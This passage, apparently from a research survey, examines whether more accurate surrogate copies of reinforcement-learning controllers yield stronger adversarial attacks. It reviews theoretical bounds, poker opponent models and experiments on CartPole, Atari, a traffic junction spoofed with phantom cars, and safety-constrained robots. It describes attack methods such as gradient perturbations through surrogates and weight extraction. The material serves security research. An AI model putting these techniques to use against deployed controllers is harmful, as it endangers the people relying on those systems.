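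The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. If copy B had frozen in its 40 wrong states, it would have shown 41 apparent weaknesses, and the attacker's first attempt would have had a 1 in 41 chance of finding the real one. An attacker who can test her candidates on the victim would still find it. The simulation lemma is consistent with these results because $e$ is the largest error in any state. It is 1 for both copies, so the lemma gives no useful bound for either.

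Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove a similar result for games that unfold over time. In their construction, one player would lose in a state that play reaches only at the end of a long chain. A copy of the other player that is wrong only in that state makes the first player appear to win there. Because discounting gives the state almost no weight, the copy's average error can be arbitrarily small, yet some best response to the copy differs from the original equilibrium strategy in every state.

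They also identify a case where a small average error is enough. If each player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the possible gain from exploiting the copies is at most proportional to their average error. This gives little support to the argument for better copies, because an attacker with such a strategy could use it without a copy. Similarly, the rule at the Cologne junction that always reported the longest queue needed no model of the lights.

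### The states an attack reaches

"In every state" is a demanding premise, and the lemma can do with less. For a fixed opponent $\mu$, the difference in value satisfies

$$|W_V^\mu-W_S^\mu|\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\left[\mathrm{TV}(p_s,q_s)\right]$$

where $d$ is the distribution of states that $\mu$ reaches when it plays the victim, with later states discounted. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, use this form, up to a constant, to bound how much more an opponent wins against a copy than against the original. The copy can be as wrong as it likes in states the opponent never reaches.

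Bounding the attacker's loss, though, requires the copy to be accurate along the paths of two opponents. The first is the opponent she trained, and she could check the copy along its path by letting it play the victim. The second is the best possible opponent, which she has not found. If the copy is wrong along that opponent's path, she may miss the attack, and her data may not reveal the error.

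The attacker's records usually come from normal operation. Suppose her copy of the controller has an error of 0.5 in states that make up 0.1% of normal play and zero elsewhere. Its average error on ordinary records is only 0.0005. If an attack spends half its time in those states, the average error during the attack is 0.25, or 500 times as large. Freihaut and colleagues call the largest such ratio a concentrability coefficient, and their bound for behaviour cloning is multiplied by it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a counterpart for learned models of an environment, which adds a term for how far the policy being evaluated departs from the one that collected the data.

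The ratio can be infinite. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a game in which the demonstrated play never enters a certain state, but a single player can force the game into it. A copy can match the originals exactly in every state they visit and still behave badly in that one, and the resulting incentive to deviate grows in proportion to the length of the game. Freihaut and colleagues strengthened this result with a game in which no method that learns from fixed records can avoid a large loss, even with unlimited records and full knowledge of how actions change the state. These results prove an extreme case of what Zhao and colleagues suspected, that surrogates fail in unfamiliar states.

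A copy may generalize from states it has seen to similar ones it hasn't. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) replaces the ratio between states with a ratio between their features, which is never larger. This helps if the features capture what matters for future reward, but a fixed dataset must still cover the features of the states a deviating player would reach.

Querying the original is a more reliable remedy. Freihaut and colleagues give an algorithm that seeks out the states where the copy is most likely to be wrong and queries the original's action there. It succeeded in simulations where behaviour cloning failed completely. However, halving the permitted loss multiplies the number of queries its guarantee requires by 256, whereas cloning needs four times the data when the ratio is finite. In simulations with a finite ratio, cloning could be more efficient.

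### Altered observations

An observation attack changes the victim's inputs as well as the states it reaches, so the copy has to match the victim on those inputs and in those states. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that a fixed attack and a fixed controller together act as a single controller. If the attack shows the victim $\nu(s)$ when the true state is $s$, the victim acts with probabilities $p_{\nu(s)}$. The bound then holds with the total variation between the victim's $p_{\nu(s)}$ and the copy's $q_{\nu(s)}$. It doesn't depend on how well the copy matches the victim on the true observations, except where the attack leaves them unchanged.

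Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogate classifiers that disagreed with their victim on about a third of altered pictures. In an attacker's model of a controller, an error that large would be about 65 times too large for the bound to guarantee anything at $\gamma=0.99$.

The guarantee is much stronger over a single step, because errors do not accumulate. Suppose the copy takes a harmful action with probability 0.9 on some altered observation, and the total variation distance between its action distribution and the victim's is 0.2 there. The victim then takes that action with probability at least 0.7. A mediocre copy can therefore support a firm prediction about the next action even when it supports none about the return.

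Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage that any observation attack can do, even one by an attacker who knows the victim perfectly. It is at most

$$2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)R_{\max}\,\max_{s,\hat s}\mathrm{TV}(p_s,p_{\hat s})$$

where $\hat s$ is any observation the budget allows in place of $s$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. They use this to justify training controllers whose responses change little under small alterations. Against such a victim, an exact copy would have little to reveal. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$ the factor in front is 19,802, so here too the guarantee needs changes in probability below about 0.005.

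### Exploiting an imperfectly modelled poker player

Game theorists studied this problem before anyone attacked neural networks through copies. In poker, a player who knows an opponent's strategy can compute a best response, the strategy that wins the most against it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested what happens when the opponent differs slightly from the model. They watched poker programs play two-player limit Texas hold'em, typically for five million hands, and counted how often each program took each action in each situation. They used these counts to build a model of each program in a simplified version of the game, then computed a best response to that model. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

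The best response to the program PsOpti4 won 137 against it but lost to the seven other programs, averaging $-129$ across all eight. The best response to A60, a very weak program from a failed experiment, won 2,170 against it, but every best response computed for another program lost to A60. An attack computed against the wrong model can therefore be worse than no attack, even when the victim is very weak.

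S1239 and S1399, two programs that differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, provide a fairer test of a nearly right model. Johanson and colleagues also had a near-equilibrium player, which plays to be hard to beat, without modeling its opponent.

| Strategy | Won against S1239 | Won against S1399 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium, no model | 70 | 68 |
| Best response to the other program | 75 | 91 |
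| Best response to this program | 106 | 118 |
| Restricted Nash response to the other program | 105 | 106 |
| Restricted Nash response to this program | 111 | 112 |

Against S1239, the best response to its near-twin won 71% as much as the best response to S1239 itself. But the player with no model already won 70, so a model of the near-twin added only 5, compared with 36 for a model of S1239. Against S1399, a model of its near-twin added 23, compared with 50 for a model of S1399. These results broadly support the trend, since a model of the right program beat a model of a similar one, which beat models of most others. They also show how much a best response can depend on details that two very similar players don't share.

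Johanson and colleagues' remedy was the restricted Nash response, shown in the last two rows. They solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and may otherwise play whatever hurts most. At $p=1$ this gives the best response to the model, and at $p=0$ an equilibrium strategy. They proved that for any $p$ above 0, any strategy that wins more against the model has a larger worst-case loss. In practice, the restricted response won less against its target but was much safer. The version for PsOpti4 won 85 instead of 137 against its target but averaged $+43$ over all eight programs. Against A60, the winnings fell from 2,170 to 582. Against S1239, confusing the two near-twins now lowered the result by only 6.

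A single $p$ treats the model as equally reliable everywhere. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this fails when data are scarce. Their target was an aggressive program. A perfect counter-strategy in the same simplified game could beat it by at most 28 per game. As they raised $p$, the responses won more against the model, but past a point they won less against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, trusting the model more made the responses easier to beat and less profitable.

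The source of the data also mattered. Johanson and Bowling built one model from a million games that the target played against itself and another from a million games against Probe, a trivial program that never folds and calls or raises at random. The self-play model should have been accurate in the situations the target normally reaches, but they found it "of no use" for computing restricted Nash responses. It had no data on situations that the target avoided in self-play but that a counter-strategy could bring about. The games against Probe covered every situation that an opponent could force the target into. An attacker who has records only of a controller's normal operation is in much the same position as someone who has only the self-play games.

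Their data-biased response sets the confidence separately for each situation a player can distinguish. In one version, the confidence rises in equal steps over the first ten observations and then stays level. Where there are no observations, the method assumes the worst about the opponent. These responses did not overfit. With as few as a hundred observed games, they brought little gain but did no harm. They were again useful with self-play data, though less profitable than with data from Probe.

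## Experiments that vary how well the attacker imitates the controller

The guarantees are almost uninformative about copies as rough as those attackers usually have, so experiments are needed to show whether a better copy gives a better attack. The most direct test is to choose one victim, build several copies of it from different amounts of data, and use each copy to design an attack on the victim. Behzadan and Hsu were the first to do this with controllers, on CartPole in 2019.

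### More recordings of the same controller

The researchers trained three victims with the standard algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO2. DQN produces a Q-network, and the other two produce a network that gives each action a probability. From each victim they recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps, equal to ten, five or two full-length episodes. They used each set of records to train a copy of the victim by deep Q-learning from demonstrations. This method first trains a Q-network on the records, with a penalty wherever the network's value for the victim's action does not exceed its value for the alternative by a set margin. The network then plays the game and also learns from its own experience.

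Behzadan and Hsu ran FGSM on each copy with a budget of 0.01. When an altered observation changed the copy's action, they gave the same observation to the victim and checked whether the victim's action changed too. The table gives the average number of such changes per 500-step episode.

| Steps recorded | DQN victim | A2C victim | PPO2 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
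| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

The attacker's number of successes falls with less data in every column. If the amount of data made no difference, all three columns would come out in this order only once in 216 tries, so this is decent evidence for the trend. The shape of the trend differs between columns. Cutting the data from 5,000 steps to 2,500 eliminated more than half of the attacker's successes against the DQN victim but almost none against the A2C victim.

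Behzadan and Hsu varied the number of recorded steps and did not report how often any copy agreed with its victim. More records probably gave higher fidelity, but they may also have made the copies better at CartPole, since the copies were still learning the game. They trained only one copy per cell, so some of the unevenness between columns may be due to luck in training.

The counts are also hard to interpret because each one combines how often FGSM changed the copy's action with how often the change carried over to the victim. Suppose the copy made from 1,000 steps of the DQN victim strongly preferred one push in most states. FGSM would rarely change the copy's action, and the count would be close to 3 even if every altered observation that did change that action also fooled the victim. Improving the attack would then require a different method or a larger budget, but not necessarily a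 more accurate copy.

The counts do not measure harm either. They are for episodes of 500 steps, the longest CartPole allows, so the changed actions either were never carried out or did not bring the pole down. Behzadan and Hsu also did not compare their attacks with random noise, a comparison Zhao and colleagues called for later that year.

### Why the score barely moved

Behzadan and Hsu's other attack used the same nine copies, but its results look quite different. The victims lost nearly all of their score whichever copy the attacker used. The attacker trains a second controller to decide at each step whether to interfere. When it interferes, the victim takes the action that the copy rates lowest. The attacker loses one point for each interference and, at the end of the episode, gains the score that the victim failed to collect.

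| Source of the action values | DQN victim: points lost | A2C victim: points lost | PPO2 victim: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from 5,000 steps | 490.7 | 490.9 | 490.2 |
| Copy from 2,500 steps | 488.1 | 487.6 | 487.2 |
| Copy from 1,000 steps | 486.4 | 487.2 | 477.6 |
| The victim itself | 491.2 | 488.2 | 490.5 |

The last row comes from a companion paper, *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, in which Behzadan and Hsu (2019) ran the attack with the victims' own value estimates. This is equivalent to having a perfect copy. They give 492 points as the largest possible loss, because a pole takes about eight steps to fall however badly the controller behaves. The best copies came within two points of that limit, so a better copy could add at most two more points of damage. Against the A2C victim, the copy made from 5,000 steps did slightly more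 damage than the victim's own values, presumably because the attacker's training went a little better.

The other reason the result is flat is that Behzadan and Hsu assumed the attacker could always find a change to the observation that produced the action she wanted. In practice she would have to compute that change from the copy's gradients, and a poor copy is most likely to fail at this step. Under their assumption, she needs the copy only to identify the worse action. CartPole has two actions, and the attacking controller can observe which one the victim is about to take, so the worse action is nearly always the other one, which an attacker could choose without a copy.

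Even so, the small differences in the table are in the expected order, and they look larger when expressed as survival times. If the victims score 500 when left alone, the pole stayed up for about 9 steps when the attacker used the best copy of the DQN victim and 14 when she used the worst. For the PPO2 victim, it stayed up for about 10 and 22 steps. Behzadan and Hsu concluded that attacks became less efficient with fewer observations. The number of interferences per episode supports this only for the DQN victim, where it rose from 7.1 to 10.6, while it fell for the other two victims.

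This would have been a better test if the attacker had been allowed fewer interferences. In the companion paper, Behzadan and Hsu also limited the attacker to five per episode. Under that limit, an attacker with a perfect copy lowered the DQN victim's score by about 463 points during training, but the PPO2 victim's by only 268 and the A2C victim's by 224. Differences between copies could have shown up against PPO2 and A2C, but Behzadan and Hsu did not test the copies under this limit.

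### Imitation or a shared training algorithm

An attacker can also try to imitate the victim more closely by training a copy with the same algorithm. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, the attacker uses a classifier to guess the victim's algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions, then fits a copy by GAIL with that algorithm. The researchers tested the resulting attacks on Pong players trained with five algorithms. They used FGSM with a budget of 0.15 to make 1,000 altered frames on each of the attacker's models. The frames fooled a victim more often when they came from a copy trained with the victim's algorithm, and the researchers took this as proof that extraction makes attacks much stronger.

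However, the models they compared the copies with had never imitated the victim and also used different algorithms. To attribute the improvement to imitation, they would also have had to attack through a model trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm. The researchers had such models but used them only in a separate test of fidelity. In that test, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a PPO victim and its copy was below 0.05 in 97% of states, while a PPO model trained from scratch was often far from the victim. They ran this test on CartPole and the attacks on Pong, so the copies whose fidelity they measured are not the ones they used in the attacks.

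Their own explanation gives little support to the idea that imitation helps the attack. They say that models trained with the same algorithm have similar gradients. If so, a model trained with the victim's algorithm but without any data from the victim should have much the same advantage.

Inkawhich and colleagues had made the missing comparison a year earlier. In all four Atari games, their imitators did about as much damage as agents of the victim's type that had never observed the victim. This suggests that imitation adds little for an attacker who can already train an agent of the victim's type. But the test was not quite even, because the imitator had a different, smaller network than the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know the victim's design, and imitation may have only made up for that disadvantage.

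Inkawhich and colleagues' weaker attackers, which predicted the victim's future reward or the next frame, are less useful for judging the effect of fidelity because they differ from the imitator in their output and the difficulty of their task, as well as in how closely they follow the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues attributed the reward predictor's weakness partly to sparse and erratic rewards. They handled noise more carefully than most researchers. Small random changes badly hurt their original victims, so they trained the victims to withstand noise before attacking them.

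Inkawhich and colleagues also found that an imitator doesn't learn which frames matter most, such as those in which the ball is about to reach the paddle. An attacker who wants to alter only a few frames needs to know this. An agent trained in the game learns it by trial and error, but an imitator learns only what the victim does, so it could predict every action correctly and still not help the attacker decide when to attack. To choose the moments, the researchers tried predicting the next frame for each possible action and estimating its value. The imitator's perturbations then did clearly more damage than they did at random moments, but less than an attack by the agent trained in the game.

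Imitation did better in a driving simulator. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) queried a victim for its Q-values, converted them into probabilities, and trained copies to minimise the KL divergence from them. They compared these copies with models trained independently in the simulator, again as Q-networks. One model of each kind had the victim's network structure and one had a different structure. Both copies gave stronger attacks than either independent model. The algorithm was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference.

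Xiao and colleagues' attacker received a value for every possible action, whereas the imitator in the Atari games learned only which action the victim chose. The extra information may have brought the copy's gradients closer to the victim's. This is a guess, because neither team measured gradient alignment and Xiao and colleagues gave no agreement rates. The results of their other black-box attack are consistent with this guess. That attack needs no copy and estimates the victim's gradient directly, by raising and lowering each pixel slightly and observing the effect on the victim's output. It also outperformed the attacks through independent models, but it needed 14,112 queries per frame. Estimating the gradient only for pixels that seemed to matter reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,100 queries, with similar damage.

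More recently, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that learns to generate perturbations from 40,000 trajectories recorded from one, two or three stand-in controllers, each trained with a different algorithm. In Pong and Qbert, another Atari game, the number of stand-ins made little difference to the damage, although the attack took longer to stabilize when it learned from several. This result points the other way from the earlier evidence, but the experiment varied the diversity of the stand-ins more than their closeness to the victim, because all three sets of recordings included the same first controller.

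### A copy at 79% and a copy at 99%

Unlike these experiments, the one by Saleh and colleagues at the Cologne junction reports how closely the attacker's copy matched the traffic-light controller in each attack. One copy matched 99% of the controller's decisions and another matched 79%. The attack using the more accurate copy added more delay with ten phantom cars per lane, but the attack using the less accurate copy added more with twenty.

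The controller picks one of eight signal phases every ten seconds. It receives sixteen numbers, the queue length and the first car's waiting time in each of eight lanes. Saleh and colleagues trained two copies of the controller, each on two episodes of ordinary traffic. The better copy learned from all sixteen numbers and the worse one from only the four that describe the attacker's own road. For each copy, the attacker then used PGD to find the number of phantom cars that would make it least likely to choose its normal phase.

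Saleh and colleagues tested whether the two copies were equally useful for attacks by comparing them over 16 simulated traffic patterns. They decided beforehand to call the attacks equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in average waiting time lay within two seconds either way. The interval extended past two seconds at both budgets. With ten cars per lane, the attack through the worse copy caused 1.5 seconds less waiting, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.3 seconds less. With twenty, it caused 1.2 seconds more, with an interval from 0.1 seconds less to 2.4 seconds more. The better copy therefore probably had an advantage at the lower budget, though a small one compared with the roughly 11 seconds of added delay. At the higher budget, it is unclear which copy was better.

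Saleh and colleagues attribute the similarity to the attack needing only the right direction of change on the attacker's own road, not a faithful copy of the whole controller. Their other results support this. With a budget of ten, adding a random number of cars raised the average wait to only 9.8 seconds, compared with 15.4 for the worse copy, so it matters how the attacker uses the budget. But a rule that always adds as many cars as possible did at least as well as either copy. When PGD attacked, it usually pushed both queue lengths to their limit. Two copies that differ on a fifth of the controller's decisions can still both predict that a longer queue gets more green time.

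The attack again did harm by making the controller give green time to phantom cars while real cars on the other three roads waited. The attacker's road had a green light 46% of the time in normal operation, 66% with ten phantom cars per lane, and 72% with twenty.

This makes the finding narrower than "direction matters more than fidelity" suggests, because an attacker who can only add cars already knows the direction. In a separate comparison at the ten-car budget, even attacks using the victim's own gradients raised the wait to only 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the worse copy, so a better copy could have improved the attack very little.

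The 79% figure also understates how useful the worse copy was for this attack. The copy made its extra mistakes because it lacked data on the other three roads, whose numbers the attacker never changed. A copy that had all the data but wrongly predicted how the controller responds to the attacker's own queue could also have matched 79% of decisions, and would probably have been much less useful.

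The attack failed when it depended on finer details of the copy. Saleh and colleagues tried a rule that attacks only when the copy's decision seems close enough to changing. The copy's decisions almost never seemed that close, so the rule attacked in about 4% of steps and caused no measurable delay. The researchers note that the rule would need a new threshold for each setting.

They compared the two copies on only one controller. When they repeated the attack through the worse kind of copy on five newly trained controllers, the wait with ten cars per lane ranged from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds, compared with 15.4 seconds for the original controller. The wait depended more on which controller the attacker faced than on whether she had the 79% copy or the 99% one.

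### Replacing the copy with the victim

Someone attacking a robot usually has many directions to choose from, so the attack depends more on the copy of the controller. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* uses three models. The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying. She trains her own controller, the surrogate, in the same kind of environment, together with a safety model that learns to tell the demonstrator's states from the surrogate's. A third model predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. To evaluate a change to the current observation, she computes the surrogate's response, predicts the next observation, and uses the safety model to score how unsafe it looks. She uses PGD to search for the change whose predicted result looks most unsafe.

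The researchers ran this attack using the surrogate and also using the victim itself in the surrogate's place, which is the same as having a perfect copy. The table compares the average safety cost of the two attacks at a budget of 0.10 on four simulated tasks, over episodes of up to 300 steps. Without an attack, the cost was close to zero.

| Task | Random noise | Through the surrogate | Through the victim | Through the victim, shuffled safety model |
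|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 | 52.8 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 49.8 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 14.9 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 | 83.9 |

A perfect copy of the victim beat the surrogate in every task, but by very different amounts. In CarCircle, where a car must stay within two boundaries while it drives in a circle, the perfect copy raised the cost by only 4% over the surrogate. In DroneRun, where a drone must stay in a corridor and under a speed limit, it quadrupled the cost. The surrogate did less damage there than random noise, so its gradients must have pointed the attacker in poor directions. These results are the clearest evidence in any of the experiments that the match between surrogate and victim can matter a great deal, but they compare only one imperfect surrogate per task with a perfect one and don't show what happens at levels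 in between.

In the last column, the attacker has a perfect copy of the controller but the wrong goal. The researchers shuffled the safety model's training labels so that it could no longer tell safe states from others. In DroneRun, the attack then did less damage than noise, even though it used the victim's own gradients. An exact model of the controller is of little use to an attacker who can't tell which responses would be harmful.

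The attack's goal also mattered on the physical robot. The attack that aimed at unsafe states drove the robot off its track in 17 of 19 runs, while attacks that aimed only to change its action did so in 10 of 25.

### Worse demonstrations and someone else's

The researchers also made the attacker's models worse by adding noise to the observations or actions in the demonstrations, or by replacing a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. This increased the errors of the surrogate and of the model that predicts the next observation by up to a hundredfold. The attack changed little in CarCircle but became weaker in DroneCircle, where a drone must fly in a circle within boundaries.

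In DroneRun, the cost ranged from 0.16 to 25 times its original level. At the two smaller budgets it always rose, by a factor of at least 2.4. The original attack was already less effective than random noise at those budgets, so the increases don't show that worse models are better for attackers. At the smallest budget, the original attack produced a cost of only 8.7, which could easily have risen by chance.

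DroneCircle looks more like the expected trend, because the corrupted demonstrations that weakened the attack also produced worse imitators. Controllers trained to imitate them got returns between −6 and 387, compared with 740 for the clean demonstrations. However, total cost is unreliable in this task because early crashes lower it.

"Model error" here also combines the errors of three models. In CarCircle, the safety model improved while the other two got worse. Its AUROC, which measures how well it separates two groups of states (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.75 to between 0.82 and 0.90. This gain may have offset the other models' losses. The experiment therefore shows that corrupting demonstrations is not a dependable defence, but it can't isolate the effect of the surrogate's accuracy.

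In another test, the attacker learned from demonstrations by a different controller that did the same task. Across 33 combinations of controllers and budgets, the median cost the attacker caused was 1.03 times the cost caused after learning from the victim's own demonstrations. Attacks based on the other controller's demonstrations beat random noise in 25 of the 33 combinations, compared with 19 for attacks based on the victim's own.

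The difference came partly from CarRun, where violations are so rare that the safety model sometimes learned nothing useful. At a budget of 0.10, the attack lowered two victims' scores by 102.4 and 129.8 points when it used demonstrations from another controller, but by only 4.9 and 0.0 points when it used the victims' own. Switching demonstrations didn't always help. In one pair of DroneRun controllers, the attack failed when it used the first controller's demonstrations against the second, but not the other way around.

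One explanation is that controllers trained for the same task share weaknesses. But the test was unlikely to show a large benefit from imitating the right controller, because the surrogate doesn't closely imitate any controller. Even when the demonstrations come from the victim, the surrogate learns mainly from the task's reward and the safety model. Replacing the demonstrations may therefore have removed only a slight resemblance to the victim. A surrogate fitted directly to the victim's actions might have lost much more.

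### Good models of a resistant controller

Some victim controllers withstood the attack even though the attacker's models fitted them well. The researchers tested controllers that Liu and colleagues had hardened in two ways. One is adversarial training, in which the controller is trained under attack or random noise. The other penalises the controller during training if a small change in its observation changes its actions a lot, the approach that Zhang and colleagues had justified with a bound on the damage.

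The attacker trained new models for each hardened victim. Their errors were about the same as for ordinary victims, and the safety model's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.95. The most effective version of the penalty still cut the safety cost from 96.8 to 0.8 in CarCircle, from 43.2 to 9.9 in DroneCircle, and from 65.6 to zero in DroneRun. Giving the attacker the victim's own gradients in CarCircle raised the safety cost only to 7.5. Even a perfect copy had little weakness to reveal, so the surrogate was not the main obstacle. The penalty also reduced performance in normal flight, at least in DroneRun, where the hardened drones collected about half the usual return (553 against 1,137).

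Adversarial training can make a controller resistant to random noise but leave it vulnerable to an attack worked out on a surrogate. In CarCircle, it reduced the loss from random noise from 48 points to between 0.1 and 15, but the surrogate attack still lowered the controllers' scores by 65 to 72 points. In DroneRun, the attack lowered the scores of adversarially trained controllers by 108 to 259 points, more than the 65.6 points the ordinary controller lost.

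These comparisons are between different victims, so they don't contradict the claim that a closer copy of any one victim gives a better attack. But a study that pooled ordinary and hardened controllers could miss that trend, because the differences in their resistance could easily hide any effect of fidelity.

### The experiments compared

Only Saleh and colleagues report both the agreement rate of each copy and the damage it did, and they tested only two copies. No experiment here uses more than three different amounts of data from the same victim. That is too few to show whether attacks keep improving with more data or stop improving past some threshold, as may have happened with Behzadan and Hsu's A2C victim.

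| Experiment | What varied | Outcome | Shape of the relation | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Hsu, altered observations | 1,000 to 5,000 recorded steps | Changed actions | Rises for all three victims, unevenly | No fidelity figures; one copy per condition; copies also learned from their own play |
| Behzadan and Hsu, chosen actions | Same | Lost score | Almost flat | Loss near its maximum; every change to an observation assumed to work |
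| *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* | Copies against models from other algorithms | Success of altered Pong frames | Copies better | Imitation and algorithm changed together |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | What the attacker could observe | Lost score in Atari games | Imitators level with independently trained agents; other models usually weaker | Networks and outputs also differed |
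| Xiao and colleagues | Imitation against independent training | Reward in a driving simulator | Imitation better | Attacker saw all Q-values; no fidelity figures |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* | One to three stand-in controllers | Attack performance in two Atari games | Flat | Variety changed more than closeness |
| Saleh and colleagues | 79% or 99% agreement | Average waiting time | Better copy slightly ahead at ten cars, behind at twenty | Copies saw different inputs; attacker could only add cars |
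| *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, surrogate or victim | An imperfect or a perfect copy | Safety cost | Perfect copy better, by 4% to 307% | Only two levels |
| Same study, corrupted demonstrations | Quality of the attacker's data | Safety cost | Falls, rises or stays level, depending on the task | Three models changed at once |
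| Same study, other demonstrators | Whose behaviour the attacker recorded | Safety cost | Median ratio of 1.03 | Surrogate never closely fitted to the victim |

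## Why a copy with the same outputs can yield attacks that do not transfer

An attack changes the victim's input, so its success depends on how the victim's output responds to that change. A copy can give the same output as the victim on every ordinary input and still respond to changes in the opposite way. Closer copies are usually expected to help because more of the inputs altered to fool the copy will also fool the victim, which is the reason Jagielski and colleagues give. That may not hold if the copy matches the victim only on ordinary inputs. Few experiments on controllers report how closely a copy matches its victim. Research on classifiers does so more often, and nearly all the measurements below come from image classifiers and malware detectors. These make one decision at a time, so the results may not fully carry over to controllers.

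### Two copies of a very small controller

Suppose a victim observes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It pushes right when the score $x_1+10x_2$ is positive and left otherwise. In normal operation $x_2$ is always 0, and $x_1$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. The attacker has two copies of the victim. She may change each observed number by up to 0.2, and she wants the victim to push left at the input $(1, 0)$, where its score is 1.

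| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | $x_1-10x_2$ | $x_1+10x_2-0.5$ |
| Agreement with the victim on normal inputs | 100% | 75% |
| Input after the best attack on the copy | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, −0.2) |
| Copy's score on that input | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| Victim's score on that input | 2.8 | −1.2 |

Copy A always matches the victim in normal operation, but the attack computed from it pushes the victim's score further from zero. Its error is in the response to $x_2$, which no normal input reveals. Copy B is wrong whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, but its attack succeeds because its error is a constant shift, which doesn't affect the direction of the best attack.

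An attacker could easily end up with a copy like A. When a linear model learns by gradient descent, each example changes the weight on $x_2$ in proportion to $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is always 0 in the attacker's records, the weight stays at its random starting value, which has the wrong sign half the time. More records of normal operation would not correct it. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks all weights towards zero, would eventually remove $x_2$ from the copy. The attack would then change only $x_1$ and leave the victim's score at 0.8, which is harmless to the victim but not counterproductive for the attacker.

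A single query at $(0, 0.1)$ would expose the problem, because the victim and copy B push right there while copy A pushes left. Measuring agreement over a wider range of inputs would also expose it. If both input numbers are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, copy A agrees with the victim only 5% of the time and copy B 97.5% of the time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, recommends this kind of check for claims that a copy reproduces how the original works. Its example is a decision tree, where a copy can score well on ordinary data while missing whole branches that those data never reach.

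Real inputs have many numbers like $x_2$. In a video game, much of the background never changes, so recordings of play don't show how the controller would respond to changes there. An observation attack may change those background pixels.

### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out which properties of the two models matter. Let $g_V$ and $g_S$ be the gradients of the victim's and the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, where a higher loss means that the model is closer to making the mistake the attacker wants. Suppose the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the change. The attacker uses all of it in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, so her change is $\delta=\varepsilon\, g_S/\lVert g_S\rVert$. For small changes, the victim's loss then rises by about

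$$\delta\cdot g_V=\varepsilon\;\lVert g_V\rVert\;R,\qquad R=\frac{g_S\cdot g_V}{\lVert g_S\rVert\,\lVert g_V\rVert}$$

The length $\lVert g_V\rVert$ measures the victim's sensitivity and does not depend on the surrogate. $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At $R=1$ the surrogate is as useful as the victim, at 0 the attack has no first-order effect, and below 0 it has the opposite of the intended effect. Using the scores from the small example in place of the losses gives an alignment of $-0.98$ for copy A and exactly 1 for copy B. Fidelity does not appear in the formula because it compares the models' outputs at a point, rather than how those outputs change around it.

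The third property they identified is the variability of the surrogate's loss. They trained the same type of surrogate on different samples of data and measured how much its loss at a given altered input varied. High variability is a problem for attacks that take many steps, because such an attack may climb a peak in the loss that exists only because of the surrogate's particular training sample. The victim, trained on other data, may have no peak there.

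To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines. They used several learning algorithms, including support vector machines, logistic regression and neural networks, and trained a simpler and a more complex version of each. They trained the victims on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others. The surrogates never received the victims' answers, so none of them was trained to imitate a victim.

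The better a surrogate's gradients aligned with the victim's, the closer its attacks came to doing as much damage as attacks computed from the victim's own gradients. Simpler surrogates had less variable losses and produced better attacks on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. Simpler victims were harder to attack because their gradients were smaller. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors.

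These results suggest why higher fidelity might not help. A more complex surrogate may reproduce more of the victim's decisions but have a more irregular loss, which makes attacks built on it less likely to transfer. Demontis and colleagues did not measure how often the surrogates and victims agreed, so we can't tell from their experiments how often this happens. When they attacked classifiers by inserting bad examples into the training data instead of altering inputs, the best surrogates were generally about as complex as the victim, so a simpler surrogate is not always better.

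### Copies that recover the weights

Jagielski and colleagues tested the other extreme, copies that are almost exact. They attacked networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces that meet at a kink wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. An attacker can find these kinks by moving through the input space in a straight line, then use the change in slope at each kink to compute that unit's weights, up to a scale factor that doesn't matter. Once the first layer is known, ordinary least squares gives the second.

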